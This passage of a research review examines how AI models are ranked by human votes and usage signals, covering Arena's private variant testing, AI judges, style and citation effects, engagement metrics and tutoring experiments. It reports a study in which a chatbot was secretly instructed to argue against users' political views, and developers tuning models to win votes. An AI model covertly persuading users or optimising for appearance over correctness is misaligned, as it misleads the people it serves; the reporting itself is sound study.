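The argument about inflated scores mixes luck with real differences between variants. If a company submits several equally good variants, one will score highest by luck. With a standard error of 5 points, the top score among 10 variants will be about 8 points too high on average, and the top score among 50 about 11 points. Arena's estimate is in this range, and its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation of identical submissions. New votes will correct the lucky score over time.

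Singh and colleagues simulated testing variants that differed in quality. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Even the smaller gain requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. In Singh and colleagues' experiment on the real site, two promising variants of one Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, which gives some support for large differences. But the margins of error were wide, and two variants are too few to show how much variants usually differ.

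If the variants really differ, choosing the best one gives users a model that Arena's voters prefer, which Arena considers a benefit of testing. But it is unfair to a competitor who enters only one variant, and the winner may suit Arena's voters better than it suits other people. Meta's Llama 4 shows the risk. The platform said in April 2025 that Meta should have made clearer that the model it entered was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

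The two sides' totals for data are closer than they appear in the table. Singh and colleagues put the share for companies' closed models at 61.4%, which leaves 38.6% for all open models, near Arena's 40.9%. They count fully open-source models separately from models like Llama, whose files anyone can download under more restrictive terms. This distinction does not affect the high shares for Google and OpenAI.

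Access to the data could matter because voters repeat questions. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard against a version of Llama 3.1 rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena is right that no humans voted in this experiment. But ArenaHard's rankings had closely matched Arena's before, so the result gives reason to suspect that companies with more data can tailor their models to the site.

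Retiring a model can distort scores even if nobody intends it to. Bradley-Terry scoring assumes that conditions stay the same, but the share of questions in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. A retired model's score is still based on the older mix of questions. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order.

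Arena has since changed some of its rules. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025. By October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* required a "preliminary" label on any score based on private testing until enough people had voted after the model's release. A company that offers a model on Arena before its general release must also confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one on Arena. Arena still shows some models more often than others, but says it reweights the votes so that this does not bias the scores.

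Singh and colleagues also asked Arena to publish every private score and to set a strict public limit on private variants, suggesting three at a time. Arena has done neither. Companies may test as many variants as the system can handle, and Arena gives them the results privately. Someone looking at a new model's score still can't tell whether the company tested one variant or chose the best of thirty.

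## Do people prefer the answers that are correct?

A ranking can be fair and stable and still put the wrong models on top if voters like wrong answers. Where questions have known answers, researchers can check by ranking the same models twice, once by how often judges prefer their answers and once by how often their answers are right. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, did this for five standard tests of AI models and found that the two rankings mostly agreed. This is strong evidence that preferences can indicate correctness, although the judges were AI models, not people.

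### Ranking models without an answer key

Remeli and Hardt removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so every model had to write its own answer. They then showed another AI model, the judge, pairs of answers to the same question without an answer key, and asked it to pick the one it was more confident was correct. They used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the judge's choices into scores.

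They used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings. It has the same formula as the gamma used for readers' ratings of texts, but counts pairs of models. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so if the rankings agree on 62 and disagree on 4, tau is (62 − 4)/66, or 0.88. The table shows the results with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge.

| Test | Models | Tau | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
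|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional subjects) | 12 | 0.88 | 6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 10 | 0.82 | 9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 0.85 | 7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 13 | 0.85 | 8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 0.56 | About 20% |

The average tau was 0.79. Remeli and Hardt left out models whose accuracy was within a percentage point of another's, which makes agreement easier. But when they put these models back for GSM8K, tau fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

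The judge could answer only 4.9% of the SimpleQA questions itself, yet its comparisons put about 80% of the pairs of models in the right order. When it marked answers one at a time as correct or incorrect, it ordered only 62% of the pairs correctly. A judge may be able to identify the less plausible of two answers even when it can't produce the right one, and over 10,000 comparisons even a slight tendency to choose correctly adds up. Some weak judges did worse. With Microsoft's phi-4 and Google's gemma-3-27b as judges, tau on SimpleQA was 0.16 and 0.24, not far above the 0 expected from a random order.

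### When both answers are right or both are wrong

In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge could not choose by correctness. The judge still tended to pick the answer from the more accurate model. When Remeli and Hardt ranked the models using these comparisons alone, tau fell only from 0.80 to 0.68, which suggests that the choices were not just noise or a liking for long answers.

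Part of the reason is a fault called echo, in which a model keeps writing after its final answer. It may repeat a phrase or make up more questions and answer them. On BIG-Bench Hard, 65% of answers had this fault. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 98% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

Remeli and Hardt tested whether echo affected the judge by adding it to one answer at a time in 500 pairs that had none. The judge in this experiment, OpenAI's o3, chose answer A 65% of the time before echo was added, 29% when A had it and 81% when B had it. In the 108 pairs where exactly one answer was right, adding echo made no significant difference.

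An untidy answer can therefore be a clue that a weak model wrote it, even if the answer happens to be right. Appearance is a useful guide only while the weaker models are also the untidy ones. A developer could teach a weak model to stop on time without making it more accurate, and Remeli and Hardt did not test models trained to win comparisons.

They corrected the scores for length, formatting and any bias the judge had toward models from its own maker, and the rankings changed little.

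It is less clear how far these results apply to votes on a site like Arena. The judge was told to choose by correctness, whereas Arena users are asked which answer best fits their needs. Every question also had a checkable answer, and Remeli and Hardt leave open whether comparisons track correctness on open-ended questions.

### Do people choose the same way?

There is less evidence from people. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a small check in which people with access to the relevant background material compared pairs of AI answers. They rated the answers equally good in 39 of 96 pairs. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times, or 72% (95% confidence interval 59% to 82%). An AI judge assigned the scores, so this result measures how often people agreed with a judge that can itself be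 wrong.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a site where people submit their own data and compare two full analyses of it by AI agents. Three AI judges also assessed 500 of these pairs. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one analysis had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct analysis in 15 of the 37 (41%), while the individual judges chose it in 68% to 78%.

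With so few pairs, the users' true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 57%. The result shows only that correctness did not clearly outweigh good charts, not that people preferred incorrect reports. The comparison also favours the AI judges, because they had decided which report was correct.

The users did seem to care about accuracy, since 48.5% of the 1,751 votes with a recorded reason cited "More accurate". But those votes record users' opinions about accuracy, which may have been based on the charts. Sun and colleagues suggest that people working on their own problems want to find the main results quickly, which charts make easier. Finding results quickly is a good reason to like a report, but it has no bearing on whether the statistics are sound.

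AI judges and people also disagree in ways unrelated to correctness. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. So the close match Remeli and Hardt found does not show that human votes would match accuracy as well.

### Taking style out of the score

If voters like long, well-formatted answers whether or not they are right, one remedy is to estimate how many votes style is worth and correct for it. LMSYS's *Does style matter* explains how the group that ran Chatbot Arena did this in 2024. They added four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

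log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature: length, number of headers, number of bold phrases or number of lists. Each γ is the weight of that feature, which software estimates from the votes at the same time as the models' scores. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the combined length of the two answers makes the difference relative. A gap of 20 tokens is 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens (20/1,020), but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20 (20/60). LMSYS then put the features on a common scale so that their weights are comparable.

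Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of extra length on the common scale multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28, which turns an even contest into 56% against 44%. The corrected score estimates how a model would do if its answers matched its opponents' in length and formatting. Some ranks changed a good deal:

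| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Remeli and Hardt's correction had much less effect, probably because their judge assessed correctness and their models differed more in ability. On Arena, many models had close scores, so a small bonus for style could lift one past several others. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini are smaller versions of other models, so their fall fits the idea that style had made up for weaker content. But LMSYS did not check either ranking against correct answers.

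The correction can also remove credit that a model deserves. When LMSYS corrected only for formatting, lists had a weight of 0.111, but this fell to 0.031 when it also corrected for length. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so some of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for length, or for whatever else long answers contain.

Style and substance are similarly hard to separate. Suppose an answer about warfarin ends with a list of six cold remedies that contain ibuprofen. The list makes the answer longer, but it is also the part a patient could use at the pharmacy. If such answers tend to win, the regression will attribute some of their success to length and lists, and a model that often writes them will lose points for something useful. LMSYS gives a similar example, a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better, and hopes to separate the two effects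 with randomised trials.

The correction also doesn't measure truth, so a short, plain falsehood gains from it as much as a short, plain fact. Arena has since acknowledged that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect factual accuracy. It now offers a second ranking that combines votes with the correctness of the claims in each model's answers. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), a claim counts as factual if verifiable information from credible internet sources shows it to be true. Visitors have to switch this ranking on.

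### Citations that don't support the answer

Citations should be a better guide than bold text, because a reader can check them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether voters prefer answers whose citations support their claims. The researchers collected 12,652 votes on answers from AI models that search the web, cast by members of the public using a section of the Chatbot Arena site. For about 800 conversations, software split the answers into claims, fetched the cited pages and had an AI model label each page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The researchers then added the count of each label to a Bradley-Terry model, much as LMSYS had done with style.

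Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar analysis in *SciArena*, using questions about scientific literature. Their voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training for the task. In the table, a positive weight means that answers with more of that feature tended to win.

| Feature | Weight in Search Arena | Weight in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
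| Length | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Number of citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.15 (irrelevant and contradicting together) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Included above |

In Search Arena, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. In SciArena, irrelevant citations counted against an answer, at least when combined with contradicting ones.

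Expertise could explain the difference. A researcher may know the cited paper and notice that it doesn't say what the answer claims it does, whereas someone asking a search engine about an unfamiliar subject has to open the link to check. The task may matter too. A researcher will be embarrassed to repeat a false citation in print, but a person who wants ideas for a weekend trip may not care which website they came from. Only 19% of the questions in Search Arena were simple requests for a fact.

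The two sites also produced their answers differently. SciArena gave both models the same 30 passages from papers and removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points. Search Arena's models did their own searching, and one model won 63.9% of its contests when set to retrieve more material and 57.6% when set to retrieve less. An answer with many citations, including irrelevant ones, may have been fuller because the model had retrieved more material. Voters could have liked the fuller answer without paying attention to the citations.

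That would explain why irrelevant citations didn't help in SciArena, where both models had the same material, but it doesn't easily explain why they did harm. Some voters probably noticed the bad citations and minded them, which suggests that their expertise, the task or both mattered. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking members of the public to vote on the SciArena answers.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer evidence that citations can impress people who don't check them. The researchers randomly assigned 303 people to see answers with no citations, one or five. Some of the cited answers had relevant links, and others had random links taken from earlier participants' questions. People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy even when the links were random. Relevant links raised trust more than random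 ones, but five citations raised it no more than one.

In Ding and colleagues' study, participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%. A check meant only moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. Participants had less trust in the answers they checked, perhaps because doubt led them to look or because an odd address made them doubt the answer. The study measured trust, not votes, but if Search Arena's users checked as rarely, most would have had little chance of spotting an irrelevant source.

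In August 2026, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and added 169 from ResearchQA, another collection of scientific questions, where 31 annotators at PhD level did the judging. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, defined as

diversity = −sum over sources of (p × log₂ p)

where p is a source's share of all the citations in an answer. Four citations of a single paper give a diversity of 0, and one citation each of four papers gives 2. Citing each of the four papers three times also gives 2, but with 12 citations.

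| Increase of one standard deviation in | Change in chance of winning, SciArena | Change in chance of winning, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of citations | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Number of citations | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 points |

When source diversity, length and content were held constant, the researchers who voted preferred answers with fewer citations. The original SciArena analysis found a small positive weight for citations, probably because answers with more citations also tend to draw on more sources. The voters seem to have wanted a range of sources without the same ones being cited repeatedly.

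The penalty for mismatched citations shows that these annotators noticed some errors, but not that they read the sources, which they had access to. A reader can see that a citation numbered 14 is wrong when the reference list stops at 12, without opening any source. All these results are correlations, and 169 comparisons is a small sample.

Hou and colleagues also had four AI models judge the same answers, and none significantly penalised the mismatches. When the team deliberately altered the reference lists, the AI judges became less likely to choose the altered answer. But wrong years in the past reduced that likelihood more than future years, which no real paper could have. Replacing the researchers who judged the answers with AI models could therefore make an evaluation less sensitive to citation problems.

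### Confident wording and missed errors

People who vote for a wrong answer may not care about the error, or they may not have noticed it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well raters notice errors. They told language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Paid raters, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked which answers contained factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers for errors.

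| Wording | Answers in which raters marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters' error counts put the three kinds of wording in the reverse order of the researchers' counts. The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, but the raters marked the fewest there. Raters were asked specifically about factual errors, so a preference for other qualities can't explain the result.

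The researchers admit that they were not strictly unbiased judges, because they knew what the study was about. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. The models, which include Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, are now very old. A separate group of raters scored the answers for overall quality, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether confidence made answers seem better or better answers seemed more confident.

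Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an answer when its wording was more certain. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared human and AI advice given to people taking a quiz, and found that the humans used hedging words, such as "perhaps", about 40% more often than the AI models. The researchers suggest that a confident style helped the models persuade, but that it may backfire when people already know the advice is wrong.

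Doubtful wording may lower an answer's rating more than extra confidence raises it. In Hosking's study, the assertive answers got only slightly higher quality scores than the ordinary ones. The cautious answers got the lowest scores, though many of them were refusals, which would also have lowered their scores. *Style over Substance* (2026) found a similar asymmetry when GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed 504 scientific papers. Adding hedges consistently lowered the papers' scores, but adding emphatic words did not reliably raise them. If human voters react the same way, a model will lose votes for expressing uncertainty, even when the uncertainty is justified.

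### When a vote tracks correctness

A simple model helps to reconcile these results. Suppose that a share k of voters can tell which of two answers is correct and vote for it. The rest choose by appearance and pick the correct answer with probability q. The correct answer then gets this share of the votes:

k + (1 − k) × q

Here k is the share of voters who recognise the correct answer, and q is the probability that the other voters, who judge by appearance, pick it. If appearance is unrelated to correctness, q is 0.5, and the correct answer will win a large enough vote even when k is tiny. If accurate models also write tidier answers, as Remeli and Hardt found, q is above 0.5, and the correct answer can win even if nobody recognises it. But if the wrong answer is longer, more confident and full of citations, q might be 0.3. The correct answer then needs k to be above 2/7, or about 29%, to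 win. If k is 10%, it gets 37% of the votes, and collecting more votes would only make that figure more precise.

The share k should be high when voters can test an answer, know the subject or have a reliable source in front of them. Even for mathematics and programming, k depends on the voter's skill and tools. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a project to collect preferences for training AI models, in which people without AI tools to check facts did worse than people with them, particularly on objective tasks. For the question about warfarin, k might be high among pharmacists and low among visitors to a public website.

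A win for the correct answer also doesn't show that the people who voted for it knew it was correct. If k and q are both 0.3, the correct answer gets 51% of the votes, but about two in five of those votes come from people who chose it by appearance.

Even voters who can tell which answer is correct may not understand it. The patient might pick the right one because her doctor once told her the same thing, and still take the cold remedy that contains ibuprofen. A programmer can run two pieces of code and vote for the one that works without being able to explain how it works. The vote would be excellent evidence that the code is correct. To find out whether the programmer understands it, a researcher could ask what the code will do with an input that neither of them has tried.

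## What do time spent, clicks and return visits reveal?

Voting and rating take an extra step that most people skip. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Every chatbot user leaves a record of use, though, so a company can measure engagement for all of them. But the same entry in that record can have opposite causes. The patient on warfarin might add a message to the log by asking what "contraindicated" means, because the chatbot was unclear. She would also add one by asking whether paracetamol would be safer, in which case she has probably understood the answer and is building on it.

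### Clicks and reading time in web search

Long before chatbots existed, search engine companies measured more than clicks, because a click shows only that a result looked promising. They also measured dwell time, which is how long a user stays on a page before the next click or search. A common rule is to count the user as satisfied if they stay for at least 30 seconds.

Dwell time correlates with satisfaction, but *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two examples that the 30-second rule, which counts longer visits as satisfied, gets wrong. One person searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" and spent 55 seconds on a page that was hard to read. Another looked up what to serve with chicken parm and spent 19 seconds on an easy page. Assessors who reviewed the searches judged the first person dissatisfied and the second satisfied.

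Kim and colleagues then estimated that a visit had to last about 160 seconds on easy pages, 175 on moderate ones and more than 200 on difficult ones before satisfaction became more likely than dissatisfaction. These figures are high partly because the researchers used equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks, whereas assessors judged 82.8% of ordinary clicks satisfied. The researchers also counted a click as dissatisfied whenever the user went on to reword the search. But some people reword a search because the page gave them a better idea, and some dissatisfied people give up without rewording it.

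A user who clicks on nothing may have found the answer already. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, call this good abandonment. Someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate on the results page and leave. The researchers, who worked at Google, sampled 3,600 searches that users had not followed with a click or another search within 24 hours. They judged how many a perfect results page could have answered by itself:

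| Country | Searches on phones | Searches on PCs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These are upper limits, because Li and colleagues included doubtful cases and could not ask the users. From the results Google had shown, they judged that the page had clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of these cases on phones and 56% on PCs. A company that counted every search without a click as a failure would have misjudged many of them.

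More activity can also be a sign of failure. During an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave some users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and the adverts looked more relevant next to bad results. Bing's executives tracked long-term progress by the company's share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by similar measures.

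Kohavi and colleagues explained the problem by splitting the number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users per month × sessions per user × searches per session

A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month and make 2 searches per session, for a total of 20,000 searches. If a bug raises searches per session to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. If users then get frustrated and have only 8 sessions a month, it falls to 17,600. A short experiment could end before the drop and record only the rise.

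Kohavi and colleagues recommended increasing sessions per user, on the assumption that satisfied people come back more often. They wanted fewer searches per session, but only if users completed their tasks, because people also search less when they give up.

### When more use means less benefit

People also return to things they wish they used less. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare an online platform to a party host whose guests have emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl because the guests seem to love chips, even though some of them hoped the host would take it away. If they had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could more safely assume that they wanted more.

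Their mathematical model gives each user an impulsive side and a considered side, and treats the considered side's preferences as what the user really wants. The user sees a series of items, such as posts or videos. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
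- q is the probability, after each item, that the considered side wants another.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the user moves on to the next one without thinking.

On average, then,

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wants and the second covers the extra ones that impulse adds. The extra items have no value to the considered side but still take time. If the net benefit would be negative, the considered side decides not to visit at all.

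Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, so each wanted item gives a net benefit of 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Harder still | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Hardest | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

A company that saw sessions lengthen from 5 items to 8 could not tell from this alone whether the user's benefit had fallen to 2 or risen to 8. If it kept making the content harder to put down, sessions would grow to 10 items and the benefit would fall to zero. Beyond that point, the user would quit abruptly, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

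Content that is hard to put down can still be good for people. If the change that raised p to 0.5 also raised v to 2.4, the net benefit would be 1.4 × 5 − 1 = 6, which is higher than the original.

The model partly supports measuring return visits, because the considered side decides whether to visit. But the user returns as readily for a benefit of 2 as for a benefit of 8, so a visit shows only that the user expects some benefit. The model also assumes that users can estimate the benefit accurately, but people who never discover that an answer was wrong will overestimate its benefit. The model describes feeds that supply the next item automatically, whereas a chatbot user usually has to type something, which gives the considered side more chances to stop.

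### What follow-up messages reveal

What users type can also show why they continue a conversation. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied remarks such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which suggest that an answer fell short even though the user hasn't rated it. They read 109 conversations from two public collections and labelled every user message after the first. They counted four kinds of negative feedback: rewording the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for something the answer had left out. Later in conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback. Negative feedback was much more common than praise, which was rare.

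Even praise was hard to interpret. In one collection, from the site that became Arena, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users were praising it for complying. In the other, WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were better written than average, so users may have been praising good answers to demanding questions.

A long conversation may also contain several short ones, so someone who sends ten messages may have had ten quick successes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) classified users' later messages and found that 36.4% were new requests, 30.5% were follow-ups with specific feedback and 33.1% were follow-ups without it.

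Sorting the messages automatically is difficult. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small, now old model, look for feedback in full conversations. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A better model might avoid many of these errors, but it would still have only the user's words as evidence.

In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) collected 194 usable ChatGPT conversations from 25 college students over two weeks, along with the students' notes on what they wanted and whether they got it. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated one. By this measure, 30.0% of conversations with follow-up messages failed, compared with 12.0% of those without. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages, and successful ones averaged 3.12.

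Ojewale and colleagues conclude that long conversations signal difficulty more than engagement. Yet 70% of the conversations with follow-ups succeeded. Students sent follow-ups in 69.2% of planning conversations and the same share of writing conversations, but the failure rates were 11.5% for planning and 26.9% for writing. Hard tasks may also need more messages and fail more often, in which case the extra messages would reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a bad answer.

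The sample was small, and students chose which conversations to submit. The failure rate for single-question conversations could also be too low, because a student who believes a wrong answer may leave at once and report a success. A conversation's length and rating do not always show errors that the student noticed. One student sent 16 follow-ups and gave a rating of 4 out of 5, but noted that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time.

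Some users learn only later how useful an AI answer was. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants rated AI answers at the time and rated 71 of the conversations again later. Only trust ratings changed significantly (p = 0.045), and most of the changes were downward. Because several ratings were tested, one result this close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 could easily be chance. But participants also described learning how useful an answer was only when they tried to use it, for example by cooking from a recipe.

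The same measure can mean different things within one product. Adobe Express, a design tool, lets people search a gallery of templates or ask an AI assistant for a design. Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku (2026) report in *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* that users reworded their requests 44.4% of the time in the assistant's chat and 33.1% in the gallery. Rewording in the gallery usually means that the templates were no good. Because most chat messages never trigger a template search, Liang and colleagues infer that people in the chat are mostly adjusting a design the assistant has made, with requests such as "make it bluer". They did not ask the users, and a request for more blue could come from someone who dislikes the design or from someone who is enjoying improving it.

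More detailed records can help predict which AI answers people prefer. Chang and colleagues tracked the mouse and eye movements of 59 online workers as they read AI answers. Software that used only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a worker would prefer about 55% of the time, and adding the movements raised this to 64%. The 64% may be too high, because the researchers selected the most useful features from the same data they used for testing. They did not test whether the movements could also predict what people understood.

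### Engagement and test scores

Schools and universities already test their students, so they are a good place to check whether students who engage more also learn more. In *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* (2026), pharmacy students who used an AI tutor for seven or more sessions had higher average scores than those who used it once or twice. But students chose how much to use it, so the keenest may also have studied more in other ways. The difference between users and non-users was not statistically significant.

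Experiments avoid the problem of keen students because researchers decide who gets the tool. In a 2025 experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, described in *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, unrestricted access to a tutor built on GPT-4 improved students' work during practice but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A version restricted to support learning largely avoided this harm. A company that looked only at usage and completed exercises would have had no reason to suspect the harm, because the log counts an exercise as completed even if the student copied the answer.

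Engagement and learning can also rise together. Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor, designed around research on teaching, with active-learning classes in a university physics course. Students learned more with the tutor and said they felt more engaged, but they spent less time on the material. An evaluator who measured engagement by time spent would therefore have favoured the classes.

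The two experiments differ in subject, age group and what the AI was compared with, so we can't tell exactly why their results differed. But in Bastani's experiment, the restricted and unrestricted versions of the AI used the same underlying model, which suggests that what a tutor gets students to do matters more than whether they use it.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People's beliefs are just as hard to infer from their usage. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether people who talk to a biased chatbot for two months absorb some of its views. In the study, 3,160 registered US voters first spent four weeks getting used to a specially built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that was secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a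 regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version. At the end, some of those with the ordinary version had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
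| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

Judging influence by weeks of use would have led to the opposite conclusion. The effect was small mainly because participants rarely encountered the argument while using the chatbot. The researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week, or 80 over the eight weeks, but the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, fewer than three in 80. Four in ten participants in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site to create more openings.

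The number of actual exposures would have been a better guide to belief than the number of weeks, but still a poor one. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments moved people who received them by about 0.068 standard deviations, far less than the open conversation did. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The difference is only about one conversation, so this doesn't show that repetition has no effect.

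The two conditions differed in much more than time, so the experiment does not cleanly compare long and short exposure. The covert chatbot made passing remarks in conversations about other things, with a median of 54 words in the sentences that named basic income. The open chatbot devoted the whole conversation to the subject, with a median of 212 words. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, whereas many people in the covert group had last encountered the arguments days or weeks before the survey. Among people with an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was larger, at 0.099.

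Part of the open conversation's effect might also have faded. In a separate test on the same site, a chatbot that gave a favourable view of social media moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. To isolate the effect of time spent, researchers would have to give one group a persuasive conversation once and another group the same conversation repeatedly, then measure both after the same delay.

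Usage also didn't show how people felt about the covert chatbot. Its users sent about as many messages as people with the ordinary version and trusted the site about as much, but they found it more biased and were less willing to keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations. The payments probably kept them active, so some might have left an unpaid service.

### What companies say they measure

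In August 2025, OpenAI said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". This would deal with the Bing problem, since having to ask the same question several times would no longer count as greater engagement. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want people to come back, and said it expects people helped by ChatGPT to want it to do more for them.

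Return visits are still a headline figure. On the day of OpenAI's statement, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, saying it was on track to reach 700 million weekly active users, up from 500 million at the end of March. This growth shows that more people find ChatGPT worth opening, but not how many of them did what they came for. The count also mixes new users with returning ones.

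In October 2026, Liang and colleagues at Adobe proposed separate measures for the quality of search results, people's use of them and the success of the task. If neither the user nor the assistant uses a result and there is no sign that it was wrong, they would count the outcome as unknown. For a design tool, they think the clearest signs of success are exporting, sharing or downloading the design.

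Even these signs are hard to record. When a user leaves the chat to export a design, Adobe's software logs the export as part of a new session, so the original chat looks abandoned. The share of chat activity counted as "meaningful action" also ranged from 7.6% to 40.5%, depending on which actions the team included.

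## Do users approve of conversations that mislead them?

A thumbs-up is an explicit opinion, unlike a download or a return visit. But a patient who has been misled into thinking ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin has good reason to give one, because they don't know the answer was wrong.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for this problem in real use of the chatbot Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

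### Three kinds of distortion

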